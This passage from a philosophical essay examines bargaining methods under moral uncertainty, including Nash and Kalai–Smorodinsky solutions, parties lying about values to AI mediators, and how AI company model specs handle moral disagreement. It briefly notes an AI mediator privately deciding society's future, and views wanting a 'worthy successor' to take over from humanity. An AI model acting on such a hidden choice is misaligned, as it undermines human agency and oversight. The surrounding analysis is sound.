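Trading votes across two questions can change the result. In the earlier example, the total view gives 10 points to the budget and 1 to who fills the future, while the human-preferring view gives 1 and 10. If the human-preferring view's 20 delegates vote for survival work, they raise its apparent chance from 80% to 100%, so the total view gains 2 points and their own view loses 0.2. To gain overall, they need more than two votes on who fills the future in return. The total view's delegates would gain even if they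 gave all 80 of their votes, because they would lose only 0.8 points by doing so.

Any deal between these limits benefits both sides, but humans get the future only if the deal transfers more than 30 votes. Newberry and Ord don't specify how delegates choose among such deals, so the method could guarantee either a human future or a digital one.

A third view can create a further difficulty. Suppose Ines divides her credence equally between the total view, the human-preferring view with n between 0 and 1, and an anti-natalist view that ranks the empty future first and the human-filled one last, because it expects humans to suffer more than digital minds. In votes between two futures at a time:

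- the digital-filled future beats the human-filled one, with support from the total view and the anti-natalist view;
- the human-filled future beats the empty one, with support from the total view and the human-preferring view;
- the empty future beats the digital-filled one, with support from the human-preferring view and the anti-natalist view.

This is a Condorcet cycle. Whichever future Ines chooses, two thirds of the parliament would prefer a particular alternative. If n were negative, the human-preferring delegates would vote for digital minds over nobody, and the digital-filled future would beat both of the others. Newberry and Ord regard such cycles as a major theoretical defect, though they think almost any method that avoids fanaticism has a similar problem.

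### Equal fractions instead of the largest product

One can also keep bargaining but replace Nash's rule. The best-known alternative is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published in 1975. It selects the efficient agreement that gives every party the same fraction of its maximum gain. A party's maximum gain is how much better than the fallback it would do under the best agreement the others would accept.

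The standard version treats the parties equally, so this example gives Ines equal credence in her two views. If the fallback is an empty future and n = 0, each delegate can gain at most 1. At a human share of x, the human-preferring delegate gets a fraction x of its maximum and the total view's delegate gets 1 − 0.5x. These are equal at x = 2/3, so humans get two thirds of the future, whereas the Nash solution gives them all of it. The next table compares the two rules for other values of n.

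| n | Human share, Kalai–Smorodinsky | Human share, Nash |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 40% | 0% |
| −1 | 50% | 50% |
| −0.25 | 62% | 88% |
| 0 | 67% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 100% |

The shares vary less under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule than under Nash's. Under Nash's rule, a delegate concedes everything if its rival's proportional gain is always larger, as happens to the total view at n = 0 and to the human-preferring view at n = −2. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule prevents this by giving each delegate the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. The human-preferring delegate still gets more for humans when it minds extinction less, so changing the rule reduces the advantage of indifference but doesn't remove it.

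Handling unequal credences requires an extra assumption. One option is to set the fractions in the same ratio as the credences, so that at p = 0.2 the total view's fraction is four times the other's. Humans would then get 5% at n = −0.25, 22% at n = 0 and 62% at n = 0.5, compared with 20%, 40% and 80% under the Nash solution. These shares are lower, but they rise about as steeply as n increases.

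Kalai and Smorodinsky also drop Nash's condition about removing unchosen options, because the best outcome a party could get affects what counts as an equal fraction. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention an old argument for dropping it, that people reasonably aspire to more when more is possible. They think this argument applies about as strongly to moral theories as to people, but they don't examine the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution further.

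### Should Ines ever want a lottery?

Most of the agreements in this bargaining model are gambles. In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2024) treats this as a reason to reject both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. He imagines an arbitrator who must give an indivisible item to one of two people. Under both solutions, the arbitrator should toss a coin. But on standard expected utility theory, a coin toss is worth the average of its two outcomes, so the arbitrator can't rationally think it better than both. By the same reasoning, it would be irrational for Ines to prefer a 40% chance of a human-filled future to either filled future for certain.

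Peitler considers reasons a coin toss might still seem attractive. People may care about the procedure and feel better about losing a fair toss than about being passed over. A toss can also break a tie or stop a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. None of these reasons makes a secret toss by an unbiased arbitrator better than both direct decisions. Peitler also notes that the American Arbitration Association, which settles disputes outside the courts, advertises that its arbitrators don't "split the baby" and find clearly for one side in over 94.5% of cases.

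His alternative is to add up the parties' utilities after setting each party's fallback at 0 and its best option at 1. He proves that only this rule satisfies a short list of conditions, including that allowing lotteries never makes the previously best option inferior. A second version gives the parties unequal weights, which Ines could set equal to her credences. If the fallback is an empty future and n = 0, the scores are again 0.8 and 0.6, and digital minds get everything.

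At n = 0.5, the delegates' vetoes lead the rule to recommend a lottery again, although it was designed to avoid gambles. Peitler considers only agreements that no party ranks below the fallback, so the human-preferring delegate can still veto any agreement that gives the human future less than a 50% chance. Above that threshold, adding ten percentage points to the chance of the human future gains 0.04 on the human-preferring view and loses about 0.053 on the total view, after weighting. The rule therefore picks the smallest acceptable chance, which is an even gamble between the two filled futures.

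Peitler's argument is in one way stronger for moral views than for people, since people can feel better about losing if the toss was fair, but Ines's delegates can't. But it assumes that Ines should choose like a single rational agent with one set of preferences. Someone who thinks each view is entitled to a share of Ines's influence will reject this assumption, and may see a lottery as the closest she can get to dividing an indivisible future.

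### Two tests of the rules

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) made an early attempt to implement such methods in software. They trained agents by trial and error in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards someone else. The agents divided their credence between a utilitarian theory, which counted all harm, and a deontological theory, which counted only harm the agent caused.

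Ecoffet and Lehman compared two voting systems. In "Nash voting", named after the Nash equilibrium and not the Nash bargaining solution, each theory has a budget of votes and spends it strategically. In "variance voting", each theory's vote must reflect its real preferences, rescaled to equal variance. With a single trolley, Nash voting always followed the theory with more credence, no matter how many lives were at stake. When the agent could also compromise by killing two people on a side track instead of pushing one man onto the rails, Nash voting almost never chose that option. Variance voting was sensitive to the stakes and often chose the compromise.

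Variance voting failed a different test, in which Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" button that scored −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. Neither theory would ever recommend pressing it, but its presence often changed the agent's decision from diverting the trolley to doing nothing, which the deontological theory favored. This happened because much of the utilitarian theory's influence now went toward opposing doomsday. Nash voting gave the same results with and without the button. The empty future affects Ines's total view in the same way that the button affected the utilitarian theory under variance voting. Her case has only three options and needs only simple arithmetic, so the problem doesn't depend on the details of the software.

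*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot with 99% credence in a utilitarian theory and 1% in a deontological one. Searching the left-hand room is slightly better on the utilitarian theory (−1 against −2), but searching the right-hand room is much better on the deontological theory (−1,000 against −10,000). Expected choiceworthiness sends the robot right, despite its 99% credence in the utilitarian theory. Szabo and colleagues prove that this method is fanatical to the greatest degree their definition allows. They suggest ranking options by their median score, weighted by credence, which they prove isn't fanatical at all. With only two views, however, the median is the score on the view with more credence, so Ines would ignore the human-preferring view until its credence reached 50%.

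The other study asked people which compromises they prefer. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, showed adults in the United States three proposals that would affect three equally large groups, for example by cutting the cost of a medical visit. In one case, the proposals would save the groups these amounts:

| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
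| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Adding the benefits favours the second proposal, while multiplying them, as Nash's formula does, favours the third. Moore and colleagues asked participants which proposal was the best compromise. They assigned 102 participants to each of four conditions, which differed in whether participants saw charts and what kind they saw. The main test used 18 scenarios in which the two rules disagreed, and collected 216 answers per condition.

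Without charts, 116 answers (54%) matched the product and 37 (17%) matched the sum. With charts, between 67% and 76% matched the product. This held even when the only chart showed each proposal's total benefit as an area, which should have favoured the sum. The result without charts is less reliable because when the two rules agreed, only 42% of answers matched them, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. GPT-4, an older language model that Moore and colleagues also tested, favoured the product even more often, but in most conditions it did no better than chance on these scenarios when the two rules agreed.

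This is good evidence that people like compromises in which no group does very badly. It is much weaker evidence about Ines's problem, because the participants compared fixed benefits to groups of patients, without gambles, vetoes or a fallback that one group found comfortable. A preference for multiplying gains doesn't imply that a group should get more because it wouldn't mind if the talks failed. The weighted sum and the Nash product also differ less in Ines's case than one might expect. If she had equal credence in her views, with n = 0 and an empty fallback, both would give humans the whole future.

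### A verdict that moved

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that maximising the Nash product is the same as maximising the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the views' gains. A gain's logarithm falls without limit as the gain approaches zero, so the Nash solution never leaves a view with no gain if it can give every view some. Maximising expected choiceworthiness, the other main approach, will leave a view with no gain whenever the other views gain enough.

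In 2019 they tentatively rejected bargaining for two reasons. First, its results depend on how decisions are grouped, which made a large difference to Ines's will. Second, the logarithm applies to each view's expected gain, so a reckless gamble can count as a safe compromise if its average result is acceptable on every view. They thought the best argument for bargaining was that it resists fanaticism better.

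Ines's case gives some support to both sides. Expected choiceworthiness has a clear advantage for views like hers, because indifference to extinction doesn't give a view a veto. But once she equalises the views' ranges or variances, the empty future affects the result again unless she leaves it out of the calculation. If she also leaves it out of bargaining, by using the worst points on the Pareto frontier as the fallback, a delegate's attitude to extinction stops mattering there too, for any n below 1. The remaining disagreement is whether a view with 20% credence should get a 20% chance of deciding who fills the future, or no chance. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt left the choice between the two approaches open in their 2024 article.

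## What does this mean for AI systems and institutions that combine people's values?

Ines can overrule both of her delegates, but nobody can overrule groups of people who have their own money, votes or weapons. Suppose an international assembly has to decide who may settle other planets. One party holds the human-preferring view and has a fifth of the bargaining power (p = 0.2), and the other holds the total view and has the rest. An AI mediator asks both parties about their values and proposes an agreement. In the formula, p now measures power instead of credence, but the arithmetic stays the same. We keep a = 0.5, and the calculations are again new.

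These parties can actually carry out vetoes and threats. A party can leave the negotiation whether or not anyone thinks it is entitled to, and if it can destroy the future, the assembly can't assume that failed talks would lead to a milder outcome. The parties' thoughts are also private, so the mediator knows only what they tell it and what it can work out, whereas Ines's delegates knew each other's utilities.

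### What a party gains by lying

If failed talks would leave the future empty, the human share is 0.4 + 0.8n. Each 0.1 by which the human-preferring party overstates n adds 8 percentage points to the human share, until humans get everything at a claimed n of 0.75. In the table, the party's true n is 0, so it considers an empty future no better than a digital-filled one.

| Claimed n | Human share | True value to the human-preferring party | True value to the total-view party |
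|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (honest) | 40% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 48% | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 100% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.1 | no agreement | 0 | 0 |

The lie carries no risk as long as the claim stays below 1 and the other party is honest. If the claim exceeds 1, the mediator concludes that no agreement could satisfy the party making it, and the future is empty.

Weak parties gain most from this kind of lie. The agreement falls a fraction p of the way from the human-preferring party's break-even point to its opponent's, so a weak party's share stays close to its break-even point and moves with it. Exaggerating by 0.1 gains a party with half the power 5 percentage points and a party with 1% of the power 9.9 points.

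The total-view party can lie too, by understating how much it values a human-filled future. If it claims that a is 0 instead of 0.5, the human share falls by 20 percentage points. It could even claim that a human-filled future is as bad as a digital-filled one is good (a = −1), and refuse any human share above 50%. But if the human-preferring party also claims that n is 0.75, it refuses any human share below 75%. The mediator then finds no division that both accept, and the talks fail, although both parties actually prefer almost any division of the future to extinction.

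People also have reasons to lie in the opposite direction. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill point out in their essay for Forethought that unusual moral views can damage people's reputations and make cooperation harder, so people tend to conform in the beliefs they profess. Their example is the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy under pressure from the US government after its president announced a revelation in 1890. Someone who sees nothing bad in a peaceful extinction might keep quiet for fear of seeming monstrous. A public survey could therefore underestimate n, while a negotiation overestimates it.

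### How a mediator could respond

The mediator could ask about n in several ways and compare the answers. Suppose the party claims that an empty future is as good as an even gamble between a human-filled and a digital-filled one, so n = 0.5. Later, the mediator describes a gamble with a 75% chance of a human-filled future and a 25% chance of a digital-filled one. It asks what chance of a human-filled future would make a gamble between a human-filled and an empty future equally good. At n = 0.5, the answer should be 50%. A party whose true n is 0 would say 75% if it forgot to match its earlier lie.

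This would catch careless liars, but a party with its own AI adviser could easily keep its answers consistent. The mediator also can't make the gambles real, as economists sometimes do in experiments with small sums of money. The party's past behaviour is weak evidence too. A party that has paid for pandemic prevention may care whether there is a future, or it may only want to prevent billions of painful deaths.

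Another response is for the mediator to average the party's claim with an independent estimate from anonymous surveys, and to accept no claim above 1. Exaggerating by 0.1 then gains the party 4 percentage points instead of 8. If the estimate is 0, the biggest possible lie wins 80% of the future instead of all of it. However, this method penalises honest parties with unusual views. With the same estimate, a party whose n really is 0.9 would be treated as if its n were 0.45 and offered 76%, which it would refuse because it sincerely prefers extinction to that share.

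Combining answers from many people creates a further problem. *Accounting for Context* (2026) shows that a broad class of methods for aggregating moral evaluations violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the combined ranking to place one option above another if everyone does. The paper interprets this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses in the pooled data. It suggests that structured dialogue could supply the missing context. Dialogue might also help the mediator distinguish considered indifference to extinction from a bargaining position, though a skilled liar could prepare for it.

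Choosing rules under which reporting a false n brings little or no gain would be more reliable. That is one reason to reconsider what the assembly negotiates about and what happens if it fails to agree.

### Would trade between groups lead to a very good future?

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask a broader version of this question. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. They doubt that most people will come to accept the correct moral view and act on it. If there are objective moral truths, they may seem so alien that people ignore them even after learning them. If there are none, it's hard to see what would lead people who start with different values to the same precise conclusions.

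They are more hopeful about partial agreement. Perhaps only a minority, possibly as small as one person in a million, will be guided by the correct view, but that minority could trade with everyone else. Superintelligent AI might help by finding deals people would miss and making contracts nobody can break.

This requires that power not be so concentrated that nobody with the correct view has any, that nobody make early decisions that permanently rule out the best futures, and that groups have some protection from destructive threats. It also depends on what the correct view is. If value on that view has an upper limit that modest resources can almost reach, trade can easily satisfy it. If value keeps rising in proportion to resources, as it does on Ines's total view, Moorhouse and MacAskill think a very good future is uncertain even without threats.

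They conclude that these arguments justify much more optimism than the narrow target suggests, but don't show that a very good future is likely, even if nothing goes badly wrong. MacAskill once thought that if humanity survives, the future would on average achieve less than 1% of its potential value. He now puts the figure between 5% and 10%.

Moorhouse and MacAskill raise many of the objections themselves. One is that people who care about the same thing may have less to trade than people who care about different things. In their example, Annie and Bob both value worship but disagree about which god to worship, so either could trade more easily with Claudia, who mainly cares about the environment, than with each other. Two existence-indifferent parties that want different beings to fill the future face the same problem. Another objection is that great wealth may not make people much more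 generous. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about 6% of what their fortunes could earn in a year.

Another objection is that MacAskill's percentage measures how close the future comes to the best possible one if humanity survives, and the essay treats extinction as an obstacle to a very good future. For a party at n = 1, an empty future is already as good as the best human one, so if that party's view were correct, extinction would be a complete success. The essay's conclusion is therefore useful mainly to people who already think a future is worth having.

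### Should survival be negotiable?

One possible rule is to exclude survival from the bargaining. The assembly would first commit to preventing extinction, and the parties would then negotiate only about who fills the future, so no one could demand concessions in exchange for letting the future exist. If the parties' proportional shares replaced extinction as the fallback, humans would get 20% of the future at any n below 1. A party that dreads extinction would benefit, since at n = −1 it got nothing before. A party at n = 0.5 would lose, because its share would fall from 80% to 20%, and it would prefer an empty future to a 20% share.

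The rule also gives the total-view party survival work that it would otherwise have to make concessions to get. In the earlier budget example, that party conceded a human-filled future in return for survival work, and each side got 10 points out of 11. If the assembly guarantees the survival work in advance and gives humans a 20% chance of the future, the total-view party gets 10.8 points and the human-preferring party gets 2.

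It is hard to call this neutral, but a narrower version of the rule comes closer. The assembly could forbid killing people or threatening a catastrophe. Such a ban doesn't assume that a future is worth having. Almost every party, including equivalence theorists such as Torres, could accept it for the sake of people alive today.

The wider version requires people to make sacrifices for a future, and perhaps to create one. This favors views on which a future is worth having. One could defend it as cautious, because an empty future is permanent, whereas people in a filled one can still change their minds. But digital minds might also be impossible to remove once they control most of the universe, so caution also supports delaying their expansion.

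An assembly could still adopt the wider rule, openly acknowledge that it is taking sides, and compensate the party that loses. In the budget example, raising the human chance from 20% to 50% would take only 0.3 points from the total-view party and give the human-preferring party 3 more. The narrower ban needs no compensation, since nobody has a right to be compensated for not killing everyone.

### Proportional shares

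A second rule would give each party control of a share of the resources in proportion to its size if the talks fail, and nobody could impose extinction. The human-preferring party would get 20% for any claimed n below 1, so most lies about n would gain nothing. It could still claim that n is slightly above 1 and that it would leave its share empty, but this would raise the human share only to 24%. The rule also stops a tiny group that would be comfortable without a deal from taking half the future.

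Future people, animals and digital minds that don't exist yet lose out because they can't attend the assembly and so start with no share. Even among those who can attend, someone has to decide whether to allocate shares by population, wealth or votes. If shares follow population and digital minds count, one side could increase its share by copying its digital members. For example, if the total-view party has 80 members and the human-preferring party has 20, doubling the total-view party in this way would cut the human-preferring party's share from 20% to 11% without anyone changing their mind.

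The rule is also difficult to enforce. If bargaining fails, a group with a doomsday weapon could use it instead of accepting the fallback set by the assembly's rules. Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that groups with different values would all accept a legal system that reliably prevented destructive threats, or that it would last. Unbreakable contracts might not help, because the technology that makes promises credible could also bind a party to carry out a threat. Proportional shares are a good rule for an assembly that can already stop its members from destroying the future, but they don't give it that power.

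### One negotiation or several

The assembly could also negotiate several issues together, as Ines's delegates did in the budget example. Parties with the same main concerns would gain little from this. A party that cares about only one issue would also gain little, because it has nothing to give in return.

A concession that a party makes willingly can still harm people outside the negotiation. In that example, the human-preferring delegate gave up help for people alive today in exchange for a human-filled future. In a real assembly, that help might have gone to poor people who had no say in the deal.

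Combining issues also creates new opportunities to lie, because a party can gain a lot by misstating its view on an issue it barely cares about. Suppose the human-preferring party wants the survival work too, and values it at 1 point. If it says so, the parties disagree only about who fills the future, and with each party's worst point on the Pareto frontier as the fallback, humans get a 20% chance of filling it. If it instead pretends to prefer spending the budget on present people by 1 point, it can appear to concede the survival work, and the Nash solution gives humans a 100% chance.

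The mediator could reduce this problem by asking about everyone's priorities before deciding which issues to combine, which would make it harder for the parties to guess which false preference would benefit them. But this gives the mediator a lot of power, since how the issues are grouped can affect the outcome more than the size of the parties. Negotiating issues together therefore works best when outsiders have some protection and the parties' real priorities are easy to observe.

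### Cheap guarantees

Moorhouse and MacAskill support a fourth rule, which is to give a small share of resources to each easily satisfied view. In the earlier division of the cosmos, a human-preferring delegate got 90% of what it wanted from 0.01% of the resources.

This rule gives a party little reason to exaggerate. Suppose the human-preferring party in that example pretends that its satisfaction rises steadily with the human share, and so gets 20% of the resources instead of 0.01%. Its real satisfaction rises only from 0.90 to 0.92. If digital minds are very efficient, the total-view party loses almost a fifth of the value it could have had. The assembly could reasonably ask the human-preferring party to accept the guarantee and leave the remaining resources to others.

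The guarantee does very little for a party that wants the future to contain either humans or nobody, because that party still objects to the digital minds everywhere else. Its members will notice that the assembly can satisfy every other party while giving up little, but can't do the same for them.

The rule also needs a way to count views. A thousand guarantees of 0.01% would use up a tenth of all resources, and a movement could split into a hundred sects to collect a hundred shares. A fixed total for all the guarantees would limit how much they use, but the assembly would still have to decide which views qualify.

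The timing of an agreement also matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that if groups used Nash bargaining now, some people might be content with goods that soon lose their appeal as one gets more of them. Once those people are very rich, they may want further resources without limit, which would make them harder to satisfy. This supports making the guarantees early. But early agreements about the distant future are easy to get wrong, so a small guarantee is safer than a final division of everything.

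### Parliaments made of software

People have begun building tools for this kind of negotiation. In the Moral Parliament Tool from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, delegates representing different worldviews divide money among charitable projects. A worldview can include an attitude to risk as well as a moral theory. A later version lets users add worldviews and projects by editing a spreadsheet. Ines could probably enter her human-preferring view, but she would first have to decide how much value it gives to preventing extinction, the question that caused most of the difficulty.

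Other researchers use language models as the delegates. *Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) introduced ADEPT, a system in which AI personas such as a deontologist and a disability rights advocate debate medical dilemmas. Zohny ran two debates about how to ration ventilators, each with six personas. One panel included a Catholic bioethicist and a care theorist, and the other had a Kantian philosopher and a legal adviser instead. Comparing panels is a sensible check, because whoever chooses the members may influence the result.

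A model acting as a delegate for a moral theory might not keep representing that theory when it deliberates with other models. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, tested six models on well-known moral dilemmas and found that they were more utilitarian in groups than alone, in the sense of being more willing to accept harm to some people for greater benefits to others. The result doesn't show that groups of models favour the total view on population.

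The format of the debate can matter as well. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), two models took turns giving a verdict and an explanation until they agreed or had completed four rounds, so the second model could read the first one's answer before giving its own. If the order of speaking or the number of rounds changes the verdict, the verdict depends partly on the procedure, much as the agreement between Ines's delegates depended on the fallback.

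A single model can also simulate the whole negotiation. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt under which a model must list the people involved and the possible actions, work out what rational bargainers would agree on for their mutual benefit, and treat that agreement as the morally correct answer. The prompt has no fallback for when the bargainers fail to agree. This may not matter for many everyday disputes, but in the assembly's negotiation the fallback could determine whether humans get 20% of the future or all of it.

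None of these published tests seems to include a view that is indifferent to whether a future exists but cares who fills it. Researchers could give a model such a view, with n set at 0 in some trials and 0.5 in others, and have it negotiate with a model that represents the total view. If extinction is the fallback, the formula predicts a human share of 40% when n is 0 and 80% when n is 0.5. If each side keeps its own share when the talks fail, it predicts 20% in both cases. Researchers could also tell only the first model the value of n and measure how often it overstates it.

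### What AI companies tell their models about moral disagreement

In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human values well enough to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that GPT models may take a side when asked, but should otherwise approach questions objectively. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

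Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose". An AI mediator that picked a fallback without telling the parties would be doing something close to this. It could instead show them how the agreement changes with each fallback and let them choose. The parties would then argue about the fallback, since each would know which one favoured it, but at least they would argue openly.

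Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wants its models to be truthful about what they know and do. If such models represented the parties, a model that knew its client's real n shouldn't report a higher one. This would prevent some of the lying, but a client could still deceive its own representative.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is not entirely neutral, because it commits the company to keeping humanity in control of how AI behaves. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 revision left this commitment unchanged. People who want a worthy successor to take over from humanity would object. But the commitment is about who makes the decisions, so humans who stay in control could still choose to fill distant galaxies with digital minds.

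Anthropic takes a different approach in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and character it wants its Claude models to have. It wants Claude to show good judgment "in the context of moral uncertainty and disagreement". *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an 'Ongoing Inquiry'* quotes a passage that recommends "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions", and criticizes this as not firm enough. Calibrated uncertainty is a reasonable aim, but it gives a model only credences. Ines found that the same credence of 0.2 can give humans none, a fifth or all of the future, depending on the method and the fallback.

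Lawfare compares Anthropic's preference for balanced answers to the liberalism of the philosopher John Rawls, who looked for principles that people with very different worldviews could all accept. It also quotes Anthropic's admission that its framework is "not fully neutral". Anthropic has begun to consult more widely, and its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. These groups can advise Anthropic but have no veto. Leaving the final decision with the company avoids the problem of hard bargainers.

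A chatbot can stay fairly neutral about extinction by explaining what each side believes, but a mediator has to choose some fallback, even if it is to do nothing. Under OpenAI's 2025 Spec, models were supposed to default to inaction when two of the Spec's most fundamental principles conflicted. If the assembly's mediator applied the same rule to moral disagreements, the fallback would be whatever was going to happen anyway. That default could matter more than the parties' bargaining power, as it mattered more than Ines's credences.
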